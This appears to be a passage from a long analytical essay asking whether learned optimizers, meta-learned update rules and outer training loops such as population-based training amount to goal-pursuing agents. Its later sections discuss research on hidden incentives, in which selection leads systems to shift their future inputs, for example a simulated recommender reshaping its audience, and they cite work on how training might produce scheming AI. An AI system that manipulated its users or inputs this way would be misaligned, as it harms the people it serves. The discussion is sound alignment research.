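Metz and colleagues' 2018 experiments apply the second test almost directly. Their rule was a network with one hidden layer of 32 units that received the gradient, the parameter's value, running averages of past gradients and the number of steps so far. They meta-trained one version to minimize the loss on training images and another to minimize it on validation images, which the inner loop does not train on. On new problems, the first version reduced the training loss faster than tuned hand-written optimizers but did badly on test images. The second reached a lower test loss than those optimizers.

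Both versions had the same kinds of input. If Metz and colleagues had frozen the first version and then decided that they cared about new images after all, it would have kept overfitting. The second version's inputs don't include the validation loss, yet it does well by that measure because the outer loop shaped it to respond to training gradients in ways that happen to help with new images. A rule can therefore be very good at achieving an outcome it has no access to, so its success is poor evidence that it is trying to achieve that outcome.

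In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, learned rules failed the third test. They meta-trained the rules on runs of at most 200 steps, then let them run for longer. On two of the three types of network they tried, the loss fell for about 500 steps and then began to rise, and the rule didn't recover by taking smaller steps or stopping. On Butlin's view of functions, this may not be a malfunction, since the outer loop never scored steps that late in a run.

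*A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) reports that learned optimizers are often unstable on unfamiliar tasks, even after meta-training on thousands of others.

VeLO is better placed to pursue an objective than these rules, because it receives the current loss and the fraction of the run completed. Under VeLO, the loss tends to stall and then drop just before the end of the run. This looks a lot like pursuit of a low final loss, but hand-written schedules that shrink the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run produce a similar drop. A more informative experiment would be to disable VeLO's usual way of producing the drop and see whether the drop still occurred by another route.

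### Success on unfamiliar tasks

The best argument that learned rules pursue low loss is that they achieve it in so many different circumstances. Metz and colleagues' rule did better than a version of Adam with eight tuned settings on most of 100 tasks not used in its meta-training. It also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits, although its meta-training had used only three-layer networks and color photographs. Celo2 works on language models about a million times larger than the networks it was meta-trained on. People normally infer goals from this kind of evidence. If a man reaches the station from wherever you leave him in the city, it is reasonable to conclude that he wants to get there, and you can then predict where he will end up without knowing his route.

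But Adam is just as robust. It dates from 2014, and engineers have since used it to train transformers, which did not exist then. The gradient supplies a new downhill direction at every step, and moving downhill by a sensible amount works on many losses. This explains Adam's robustness without supposing that Adam wants anything. A learned rule receives the same gradient, so much of its robustness may come from its input.

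How researchers have improved generalization also supports this reply. Earlier learned rules rescaled their inputs but used the network's raw output as the step. Moudgil and colleagues found that simply rescaling the output as well made their rule generalize well to large tasks. Harrison and colleagues worked out mathematically when the training of a simple model stays stable, and used the results to modify a learned optimizer. The modified optimizer could handle tasks far from those in its meta-training. Both changes made the rule's behavior more predictable without giving it any more information about its objective, which is how one would expect to improve a fixed rule.

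A system that pursues low loss would also do well on new tasks, so success is consistent with both explanations, and failures are more useful for telling them apart. The man who wants the station will look for another route when he finds a bridge closed, but the learned rules in Sobotka and colleagues' long runs went on as before.

### A rule that receives rewards

Discovered reinforcement-learning rules, such as Learned Policy Gradient and Disco103, are a harder case. The outer loop scores a rule by the rewards that learners collect after the rule updates them. The rule has partial access to this meta-objective, because its inputs include the rewards a learner has already collected but not those it will collect after the next update.

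Suppose DeepMind judged Disco103 by how entertaining its learners are to watch, but left the games' scores alone. The frozen rule would still train learners to score points. If someone instead changed a game so that losing a life earned points, the rule would presumably train new learners to lose lives. In both cases the rule follows the reward input, which agrees with the meta-objective only because the designers built both from the same numbers.

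The third test gives a split result. The rule and the learner together compensate when someone reverses a game's controls during training, and Dretske's account explains this naturally. When reward follows an action, the rule strengthens the connection between what the learner observed and what it did, and Dretske counts such a tendency as a desire for reward. The learner has this desire only as long as the rule keeps updating the learner.

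The meta-objective is that learners do well after the rule has trained them, so a rule that pursued it would have to detect when its teaching was failing and try to teach differently. In Gaspard's experiments, two of the five learners on Space Invaders ended up below the average score of those with an untrained teacher, even though the trained teacher received their rewards throughout. The trained teacher may have been pursuing the meta-objective incompetently, and a rule whose memory lasted for a learner's whole training might learn to change its methods. But a human teacher who wanted two pupils to succeed and saw them fall that far behind would probably have tried something else.

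## Speed of change as the dividing line

Wang and colleagues' network had 100 pulls to learn about each new bandit, while the outer loop took 20,000 bandits to produce the network. Gaps like this suggest another way to draw the line, by calling whatever changes slowly the base process and whatever changes fast the learned system. This works well for learned update rules because speed is relative. A rule's parameters change more slowly than the weights of the network it trains, so the rule is the base process for that network. But they change faster than the outer loop's settings, which usually stay fixed, so the rule is the learned system relative to the outer loop.

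### Counting updates

The most developed version is *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model and its training as a stack of learning problems that run at different speeds. A component can be a set of weights, a running average inside an optimizer or the memory of an attention layer. Its update frequency is the number of times the component changes per unit of time, where one unit is one update step on one data point. Component A is faster than component B if A has the higher frequency, or if their frequencies are equal and computing B's state at a given time requires A's state at the same time. If neither component is faster than the other, they share a level. The levels are ordered from the fastest at the bottom to the slowest at the top.

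Suppose a language model trains on batches of 500 sequences, each 2,000 tokens long, so that a batch contains a million tokens. It uses linear attention, which keeps a separate memory for each sequence and changes it at every token. A learned update rule, which takes momentum as one of its inputs, changes the weights after each batch, and an outer loop adjusts the rule after every run of 1,000 batches. Counted in updates per token, the frequencies are:

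| Component | Meta-training | Training with the rule frozen | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Momentum | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Weights | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Parameters of the update rule | 1 in a billion | 0 | 0 |

Standard attention doesn't fit into this table because it has no memory that changes gradually. It recomputes its result from the whole context each time, and Behrouz and colleagues give it a frequency of infinity.

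The order by speed is clear, but it doesn't match the two-level picture, which puts a network's weights and activations together in the learned system and gradient descent outside it. Ordering by speed groups the weights with training on the slow side and leaves only the activations on the fast side. The update formula has a place in the ordering only if something adjusts it, so Adam's formula and a frozen learned rule, which never change, are left out.

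### Momentum as a level of its own

Momentum and weights tie in the table, and Behrouz and colleagues use the pair to argue that even an ordinary optimizer contains two levels. In its simplest form, gradient descent with momentum is

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta \nabla L(W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1}$$

The gradient of the loss $W^2/2$ is $W$. If $W = 1$ and $m = 0$ initially, and $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives $m = 0.1$ and $W = 0.9$, and the second gives $m = 0.19$ and $W = 0.71$.

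The first equation is itself a step of gradient descent, but on a different objective:

$$-\langle m, \nabla L(W_t) \rangle$$

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This quantity falls as $m$ lines up with the latest gradient, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\nabla L(W_t)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta \nabla L(W_t)$ to $m$. The inner problem is therefore to fit $m$ to the gradients, and the outer problem is to use $m$ to improve the weights. Practical versions also shrink $m$ at every step, which corresponds to a penalty on its size. With the usual shrinkage factor of 0.9, the last 43 gradients account for about 99% of the total.

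Linear attention has the same form. Its memory is a matrix $M$, and each token adds the outer product of a value vector $v$ and a key vector $k$. This update is a gradient step of size 1 on $-\langle Mk, v\rangle$. Behrouz and colleagues therefore claim that optimizers and architectures are fundamentally the same concept at different levels, with optimizers fitting a memory to gradients and architectures fitting one to tokens. They extend the claim to learned optimizers, which they say differ from hand-written ones only in frequency and in the data they compress.

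The algebra is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because any running total can be described as gradient descent in the same way. A cash register that adds each sale to the day's takings performs gradient descent on an objective equal to minus the total times the latest sale. The register doesn't search for anything, and the objective has no minimum, since it keeps falling as the total grows. The same is true of the simple form of momentum. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, neither is an optimizer, because neither compares options against an objective represented inside it. Nested Learning makes optimizers and architectures look alike partly by defining an optimization problem very loosely.

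The tie-break has its own problem, because its result depends on how the steps are numbered. Training is a loop in which the weights determine a gradient, the gradient changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights. Behrouz and colleagues number the steps so that computing the weights at step $t$ requires the momentum at step $t$, which makes momentum the faster of the two. But a programmer could just as well give each momentum the same number as the weights that produced its latest gradient. The momentum at step $t$ would then require the weights at step $t$, so the weights would be faster, even though both programs would produce the same network.

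### What a gap in speed buys

Speed still matters, and mathematicians who study coupled learning processes have good reasons for wanting one to be much slower than the other. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains the motivation. When each step of an outer loop depends on the result of an inner loop, the traditional method is to run the inner loop until it has nearly settled, take one outer step, and repeat. Running both at once, with the outer loop much slower, can have the same effect. The outer quantity barely changes while the inner loop settles, so the inner loop stays close to settled as the outer loop moves.

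A small example shows what happens otherwise. Let $\theta$ be a setting that the outer loop adjusts and $w$ the result of the inner loop, and change both together at every step:

$$w \leftarrow w + b\,(2\theta - w), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,(\theta - w)$$

If $\theta$ stays fixed, $w$ settles at $2\theta$. The outer step is then $-a\theta$, which moves $\theta$ towards zero. But if $w$ is still near zero when the outer loop updates $\theta$, the step is positive and moves $\theta$ away from zero.

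Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $w$ at 0. With an inner step size of $b = 0.1$ and an outer step size of $a = 0.01$, $\theta$ falls to about 0.1 after 200 steps and 0.002 after 500. With both at 0.1, $\theta$ oscillates around zero, and the swings grow to about 17 in each direction by step 500. Reducing both step sizes equally slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the outer loop is faster, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, $\theta$ passes 2,000 within 100 steps.

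In all three runs, $\theta$ and $w$ change once per step, so update frequency can't distinguish the run that converges from the two that don't. The relevant speed here is how far a quantity moves at each update.

It is also a matter of degree. In actor-critic training, the critic usually learns quickly and the actor slowly, and both step sizes shrink over time, the actor's as $1/t^\sigma$ and the critic's as $1/t^\nu$. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) derives a limit on the critic's average squared error, in which the part due to the actor's drift shrinks as

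$$\frac{1}{t^{2(\sigma - \nu)}}$$

If $\sigma$ exceeds $\nu$ by 0.3, a million steps reduce this factor to about 0.00025. If the difference is only 0.1, the factor is still 0.063, and the drift can dominate the critic's error. No particular gap between $\sigma$ and $\nu$ marks where one process becomes two.

Classifying by speed of change also mislabels the parts of actor-critic training. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyzes a version with three speeds. For any given policy, the environment first settles into a stable pattern of how often each situation occurs. The critic then settles on its estimates, and only after that does the actor change. The environment is therefore the fastest part, although nobody trained it. The actor would count as the base process because it is the slowest, even though it chooses the actions.

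*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) swaps the speeds, making the actor fast and the critic slow. The usual arrangement approximates policy iteration, which repeatedly works out how good the current policy is and improves it a little. The reversed one approximates value iteration, which repeatedly finds the best actions according to the current estimates and improves the estimates a little. Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that the reversed algorithm also ends up close to the best possible policy when every situation has its own entry in a table. In their experiments it performed about as well as the original. Their proof allows the faster part's step size to be larger by a factor of only $\log n$ after $n$ updates, which is about 14 after a million, as long as the factor keeps growing.

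The actor has the same function in both algorithms. If it is an agent in one, it is hard to see why a different step size would stop it from being an agent in the other.

### When the gap closes

Hubinger once gave a reason for expecting inner learners that seems to depend on speed. In reinforcement learning, training typically changes the weights after an episode is over, so any learning during the episode has to happen in the activations. Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, objected in the discussion under Demski's post *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020) that an engineer could update the weights after every observation. He suspected that a recurrent network trained on bandits in this way would still learn to learn.

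Hubinger replied that training can't use the result of an action until the network has taken it, so the network itself has to do any learning needed to choose the action well. Mikulik doubted that anything worth calling learning could happen within a single step. Hubinger gave the example of predicting what a person will write next, which can require working out from the prompt what the person is trying to do. Mikulik accepted the example but didn't think it showed that the network needed to contain a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

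Hubinger's reply distinguishes what a network works out before acting from anything learned afterwards, and this difference in order holds however fast training is. But it doesn't separate the network's memory from its weights, since a bandit player's memory also can't register a reward until after the pull. If both change after every pull, they have the same update frequency, and which one the tie-break ranks as faster depends on how someone numbers the steps.

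The size of the changes could still tell them apart. A first win on an untried arm should raise the estimate of its payoff from 0.5 to 0.667. An estimate moving towards the same outcome at 0.00005, the learning rate of Wang and colleagues' outer loop, would rise only to 0.500025. But engineers choose that rate to keep training stable. If they could safely raise it, the difference would shrink, even though the weights would still change by gradient descent on the base objective.

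Models that keep learning in use pose a different problem, because their parts can change at many speeds, with no obvious place to draw a line. Behrouz and colleagues propose replacing some of a transformer's fixed layers with a chain of blocks that update their weights on different schedules. Suppose that four blocks update every 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 tokens. During a conversation of 5,000 tokens, the first changes 312 times, the second 19 times, the third once and the fourth not at all. Someone studying that conversation could reasonably treat the fourth block as already trained and the first as still learning. Over a year of conversations, all four would be learning, while during a ten-token reply, all four could usually be treated as fixed.

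Behrouz and colleagues conclude that such a model has no clear border between training and use. It is either receiving input or isolated from it. That seems right for their design, and it means that any dividing line based on speed of change must specify a time period.

Two loops can also run at the same speed and still be easy to tell apart. In the earlier step-size example, the outer loop could adjust $\eta$ after every step within a run instead of starting again. After the first step, the meta-gradient of −50.95 and an outer step size of 0.0001 would raise $\eta$ from 0.05 to about 0.055, and the next inner step would continue with the new value. Both loops now update once per step, but the inner loop changes the parameters according to the slope of the loss, while the outer loop changes $\eta$ according to how well the last parameter change turned out. An outer loop that acts after every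 step can still alter how learners behave.

### Slow but tied to real outcomes

In the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern offers a different account of what outer levels have in common. Gwern argues that many systems combine a fast, efficient inner process that relies on substitutes for real outcomes with a slow, wasteful outer process that responds to the outcomes themselves. The outer process is a backstop because it eventually corrects the inner one when the substitutes mislead it.

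Bankruptcy is one of the essay's main examples. A company makes millions or billions of decisions, and whether it survives is a single bit of information about all of them. Nobody could run a business on that alone, so companies use faster measures, such as the number of daily users. These can be badly wrong, but a company that does well by them and never makes a profit will usually fail eventually. DeepMind trained its capture-the-flag players in a similar way. Each of 30 players learned from points for flags and attacks, while a slower process selected players by which matches they won. A player could collect plenty of points and still lose, and the slower process would then tend to replace it.

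This explains why anyone would want the slow level, which counting updates does not. It also fits some learned optimizers very well, such as the version of Metz and colleagues' 2018 rule that followed training gradients but was scored on validation images.

Other cases fit badly. When a recurrent network learns to play bandits, the inner learner and the outer loop respond to the same payouts, so neither uses a substitute measure. A slow process can also have the worse measure. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the outer loop that chose overly small step sizes was slow, but its short-run objective was a substitute, and there was no process above it to correct it.

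Gwern's example of pain suggests that slowness may not be essential either. The essay treats the unpleasantness of pain as an outer signal within a single body, which keeps a person's plans tied to the condition of their skin and joints. Yet a hot stove hurts almost at once, much sooner than most plans succeed or fail. It seems to matter more that the person can't easily dismiss the pain. Gwern cites an attempt to build gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure in real time to warn people who had lost the ability to feel pain, for instance through leprosy. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. After the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. The signal was fast and tied to real damage, but it failed as a backstop because the patients could override it to carry out their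 plans.

So slowness, contact with real outcomes and the power to overrule need not occur together, but an agent can have all three. A shop owner might look at the accounts once a year and replace the manager if the shop has lost money. In between, the manager makes hundreds of decisions, guided by how busy the shop looks. If there were no owner and a year of losses closed the shop automatically, the slow level would act just as rarely, on the same figures, and the manager would still lose the job. The two arrangements are equivalent for predicting next week's orders, because both are effectively fixed over a week. But unlike the automatic rule, an owner who learned that roadworks had kept customers away might give the manager another year.

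## Selection among learners as the dividing line

The line between process and agent might separate selection among learners, which would belong to the training process, from learning within each of them, which would belong to the trained system. Similarly, a shop owner who replaces a failing manager changes who runs the shop, while a manager who learns on the job is the same person running it differently. Unlike a line based on update frequency, this one would still apply if selection and learning both happened at every step.

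### Change between learners and change within them

Evolutionary biologists have long argued about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, a question they call the levels of selection. Much of the argument uses an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to machine learning as well as biology:

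$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a trait of a learner, $\bar\theta$ is its average over the population, and $w$ is the number of copies a learner leaves, scaled so that the average is 1. The covariance is positive when learners with more of the trait leave more copies, so the first term is the change due to selection between learners. The second term is the average change within learners, weighted by the number of copies each leaves.

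Suppose that two learners, each standing for half of a large population, cooperate in some game with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Learning lowers both probabilities by 0.05. Copying then gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.5. The two terms are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.8}{2} - 0.5 = 0.15$$

$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta) = \frac{0.5 \times (-0.05) + 1.5 \times (-0.05)}{2} = -0.05$$

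Average cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although every learner becomes less cooperative. Anyone who studied only the learning algorithm would have predicted a fall to 0.45.

The equation is true of any population because, as Frank says, it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It can't establish what caused the change. Explanations by selection are causal, whereas a trait can accompany success without contributing to it, according to slides for a Lakatos Award lecture at the LSE (2010).

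This matters most when the investigator sorts individuals into groups. Suppose a laboratory runs ten learners on each of two computers. Eight learners on the first computer and two on the second are good, and the laboratory deletes the rest. The share of good learners rises from 50% to 100%. With the computers as groups, the Price equation attributes 18 of those 50 percentage points to selection between computers, even though the laboratory never compared the computers. A review of the philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a case of this kind. Okasha argues that covariance between groups does not establish selection between them, because the covariance may be a by-product of selection among their members.

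"Level" can also mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that biologists have often conflated. The two that matter here are which things get copied and which things interact with their surroundings in ways that affect the copying. When engineers meta-train an update rule, they keep the rule and discard the network it trained, but the rule's score comes from that network.

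### A game against one's past self

Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines selection among learners with learning within each one. As *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes it, many learners train in parallel, each with its own settings, such as a learning rate. At regular intervals, the method replaces the weights and settings of any learner that scores badly with those of a better one, then randomly alters the copied settings.

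Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used this method to show that adding selection can reverse learners' behavior while their reward stays the same. They worried about systems that improve their scores by changing the inputs they will meet later. For instance, a news recommender could make its audience easier to predict by driving away readers with unusual tastes. Training a system to value only its immediate reward seems to prevent this, since changing future inputs can't improve that reward.

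Their main test of the safeguard is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now than cooperating and lowers the next reward by 1, whatever the previous move was. A learner therefore averages −0.5 per step if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates.

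The learner is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and it can't observe its previous move. Krueger and colleagues trained such learners with REINFORCE, a simple hand-written algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. They set the discount factor to zero so that only the reward on the current step counted, and the learners defected, as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. After each interval, the worst fifth of the learners copied the best fifth, and the program randomly altered the learning rates. It compared learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and intervals as short as a single step. Even though the program scored only that last reward, learners in large populations often came to cooperate, and more so when the intervals were short.

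Selection on one step's reward can favor cooperation because a learner's last two moves usually resemble each other. A learner that cooperates with a steady probability $p$ has an average reward of

$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

This is −0.4 for a learner that cooperates 20% of the time and −0.1 for one that cooperates 80% of the time, so the second is more likely to be copied. Meanwhile, REINFORCE makes both less cooperative, as in the Price example.

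Krueger and colleagues illustrate the process with five learners that all cooperate, with learning switched off. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so another copies it. On the next step the new defector earns 0.5, because its own previous move was cooperation, while the original defector earns −0.5. The original then copies the new one, which changes nothing because both already defect. Krueger and colleagues describe this as a repeating cycle, but under the same rules it soon ends. On the third step both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators earn 0, so one defector copies a cooperator. The other does the same after the fifth step. Defection stops spreading because a defector earns more than the steady cooperators only on the step after it has cooperated.

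### Why the learners cooperated

Krueger and colleagues suspected that an outer loop might reward cooperation because it scores learners over a longer period, or because it picks up the correlation between a learner's current move and its previous one. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that had only one of the two properties.

To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE algorithm as the outer loop, which maximized total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation increased only when the interval was longer than one step. That makes sense because a one-step total never includes the benefit of having cooperated. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so it must also have been using the correlation.

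To isolate the correlation, the experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future reward, so the learner estimated only the average immediate reward for each move. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous move, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the learner repeated its preferred move most of the time. Defecting therefore usually followed defection, which pushed the estimate for defecting towards −0.5, and cooperating usually followed cooperation, which pushed the estimate for cooperating towards 0. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, with both estimates close to −0.07.

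The Q-learning result is fragile. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 ended in cooperation, and only because Krueger and colleagues had given the learner an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such help, it always learned to defect. The experiment still shows that one learner, with no rivals and no copying, can end up behaving as if it valued the future, so selection among learners is not the only possible cause of this behavior.

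A supervised test had a similar design. A predictor guesses two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. Guessing above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and removes the first number's entire variance from the next round's error. Predictors trained by gradient descent alone almost never guessed this high, but they often did when trained with population-based training and large populations.

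### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. That learner is a rival in the next comparison, so cooperating lowers the cooperator's relative score.

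In both tests the remedy reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and with it, play in the Q-learning runs was never mostly cooperative. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and one-step intervals, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy needs environments that are interchangeable and don't affect one another.

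An earlier DeepMind study helps explain why it works. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 50 learners in five-player games. In one game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In the other, players destroy the apple supply if they pick too fast. Population-based training alone did not produce cooperation in either game. Total reward fell to about zero in the cleaning game and stayed low in the other.

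The difference is who benefits. A player who cleans helps the other four as much as itself, including any who never clean, so selection on individual reward favors those who stay among the apples. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the benefit goes to the same learner one step later, when it is probably still cooperating. Context swapping removes that advantage. Wang and colleagues did the reverse in one experiment by matching cooperative players with one another. This worked very well when the players also had an evolved reward for how others were doing, but made no difference without it.

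Their other solution used selection at two levels. Each player had its own policy, but all five players in a game shared a small network that added to their rewards according to how well everybody was doing. The outer loop copied the policies that earned the most individually and the reward networks that earned the most for the group. With randomly chosen partners, this did as well as matching cooperators with each other. In the cleaning game, the selected networks mostly rewarded a player when others received rewards. When each player had its own reward network, selected on that player's score, the networks gave no benefit in the cleaning game and only a moderate one in the other game.

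Wang and colleagues point out that this isn't a standard case of multilevel selection, because policies constantly switch reward networks. But it is still a clear example of an outer criterion becoming a reward that learners receive directly. The group's total reward decided which reward networks survived, and those networks then gave each player an immediate incentive to cooperate. In the game against one's past self, by contrast, the learner's reward did not change.

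### A simulated news service

To see whether the effect could matter outside such small games, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing an article on a topic makes that type of reader more interested in the topic. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

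With 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the readers' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the audience. The program copied weights without changing any settings, so better learning rates can't explain the result.

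Since more accurate recommenders might have more influence on their audience, Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with smaller changes in the audience than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with larger changes above it. A recommender may need to be fairly accurate before there is anything for selection to exploit.

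Recommendations change readers by design in the simulation, so the results don't show how strongly real recommendations do. The results also held only when the audience started out evenly mixed and the mix changed faster than individual interests. Context swapping failed in this simulation, probably because the audiences became so different that a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next.

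### What later work adds

These experiments are early work on the subject. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented a first version of *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* at a workshop in 2019, and the main learner had one parameter. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) cites the results in discussing how training might lead a system to care about more than its current task. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 systems that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which engineers keep the one that does best in the last game. That would favor anything a system did in earlier games that helped it in the last one. But he adds that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Choosing one system out of 1,000 amounts to halving the field about ten times, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight after every batch.

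Work on population-based training has mostly been concerned with the opposite fault, that selection is too greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* gives the example of choosing learning rates by current accuracy, which can lead to poor performance later in training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) links the greediness to how often selection takes place. These findings seem at first to contradict the 2020 result, in which population-based training made shortsighted learners cooperate for later reward.

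The two findings are consistent because selection can favor a sacrifice only if the learner's line of copies survives long enough to benefit, and the delay differs between the two cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating comes one step later, often before the learner has been compared with others many times. The benefit of a high learning rate may take thousands of steps to appear, and by then learners with better immediate scores may have replaced the learner with the high rate.

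Engineers now use the method on language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which learning rates across the population rose early and then fell. Selection generally favored large, noisy updates that took little compute at first, and more cautious ones later. The best model's history jumped repeatedly between quite different settings. This schedule existed only in the sequence of copies and alterations that led to the final model, not in any single learner.

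The 2020 effect could appear in such a run only if a model's answers influence the tasks it receives later. If the tasks come from a fixed collection, a model can't improve its future inputs, so selection can't favor models that do. A model that keeps learning from conversations with its users would be closer to the simulated news service.

### Outer loops without a population

Population-based training copies learners through selection and adjusts them through learning. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models a very large population with separate mathematical operators for training and for selection and mutation, though it assumes that they act on different time scales. Most learned optimizers come from a different kind of outer loop, and it isn't obvious that such loops involve selection.

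Frank distinguishes outer loops by what they pass on. In heritable learning, copies inherit what a learner has learned, as in population-based training. In non-heritable learning, they inherit only what the learner started with, so the outer loop improves the ability to learn. Frank's example is a model by Hinton and Nowlan, in which an organism succeeds if a string of 20 binary digits matches a target. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching. If each organism can try random changes during its life, strings that begin closer to the target are more likely to reach it, and so leave more copies. Selection can then move the strings toward the target gradually, even though the copies inherit only the original string.

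Meta-training an update rule generally resembles the non-heritable case, since only the rule survives. The resemblance is incomplete when there is only one rule, as is often the case, because a population of one has no covariance between traits and success. All of the change then falls in the second term of the Price equation, so on a literal reading there is no selection.

Frank extends the account to single learners by replacing the covariance with other quantities in the same place in the formula, such as the step size in gradient descent. This lets Frank compare some nested gradient methods to group selection. One of them, the lookahead optimizer, takes several ordinary training steps and then moves a stored set of weights partway towards the result. Its mathematical form is similar to that of group selection, but the stored weights have no competitors.

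Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law sorts optimizers into parts without showing that any of them simulates evolution. Grimmer derives a stricter condition for populations that reproduce asexually. Gradient descent can faithfully follow one lineage in such a population if each step includes random noise with variance

$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

to a first approximation. Here $\mu^2$ is the variance that mutation adds in each generation $g$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $V_g$ is the variation within the lineage, which acts as the learning rate. In one dimension, if mutation adds 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the noise must have a variance of 0.011. If the learning rate instead rose by 0.01, the required variance would be negative, which is impossible. Adam fails the condition even with added noise, unless someone changes how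 it handles momentum. So gradient descent can be a simulation of selection, but an ordinary training run, which doesn't include this noise, is not one.

VeLO's outer loop is an intermediate case. Evolution strategies make random changes to the rule that average zero, so their formula for the meta-gradient gives the covariance between change and score, divided by the variance of the changes. This is Price's selection term in all but scale. But the program combines all the results into one small update to a single set of parameters, rather than copying the best rule. For small random changes, the chain rule would give the same update without testing other versions of the rule. A line based on selection would therefore separate an outer loop that uses evolution strategies from one that uses the chain rule, even though they do the same job and could produce the same rule.

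### Where the farsightedness is

The selection criterion also fails to separate agents from processes where a population exists. Population-based training selects among learning rates, which are not agents. And an agent can do the selecting, as a breeder does. Grimmer recounts that the biologist Sewall Wright, who had worked on cattle breeding, thought the best results came from keeping many small herds and sending the superior bulls to the others. Wright proposed that evolution in the wild could work similarly. A breeder picks a bull because of the calves it is likely to father, but the bulls' genes could spread in the same pattern in the wild without anyone picking.

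The prisoner's dilemma experiment shows that a system can act for the sake of later reward even when none of its parts does. The learner is a single number, so it cannot store a forecast. REINFORCE counts only the current reward, and so does the comparison between learners when the intervals are one step long. An engineer who checked each part for a long-term objective would find none, yet the population would still give up a reward of 0.5 now for 1 on the next step. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure is an incomplete specification, because the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how a system improves its score.

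Whether the population pursues later reward, or selection has merely favored behavior that happens to bring it, depends on what the population does when the behavior no longer brings that reward. Context swapping comes close to testing this, since it leaves the rewards alone and changes only who receives the benefit of cooperation. The population mostly stopped cooperating, so it passes something like Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. A cooperative learner frozen and removed from the population would fail, because it would go on cooperating, and lose 0.5 at every step, even if its previous move no longer affected its reward.

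## The brain's evolved learning rules as a precedent

Natural selection also acts on a population of learners. Animals' genes influence the circuits that make some experiences rewarding and the plasticity rules that determine how connections between neurons change with activity. These circuits and rules train each animal's brain during its lifetime. Some of those brains belong to people, who are agents by almost any definition, so the brain is an obvious precedent for the claim that a learning rule produced by an outer loop, rather than written by hand, can create agents.

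There may be a third layer, if learning driven by dopamine trains part of the brain to run a faster learning algorithm of its own.

| Process | What it changes | What it responds to | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes in a population | Survival and reproduction | Over generations |
| Dopamine-driven learning | Connections between neurons | Rewards that differ from expectations | Over many trials |
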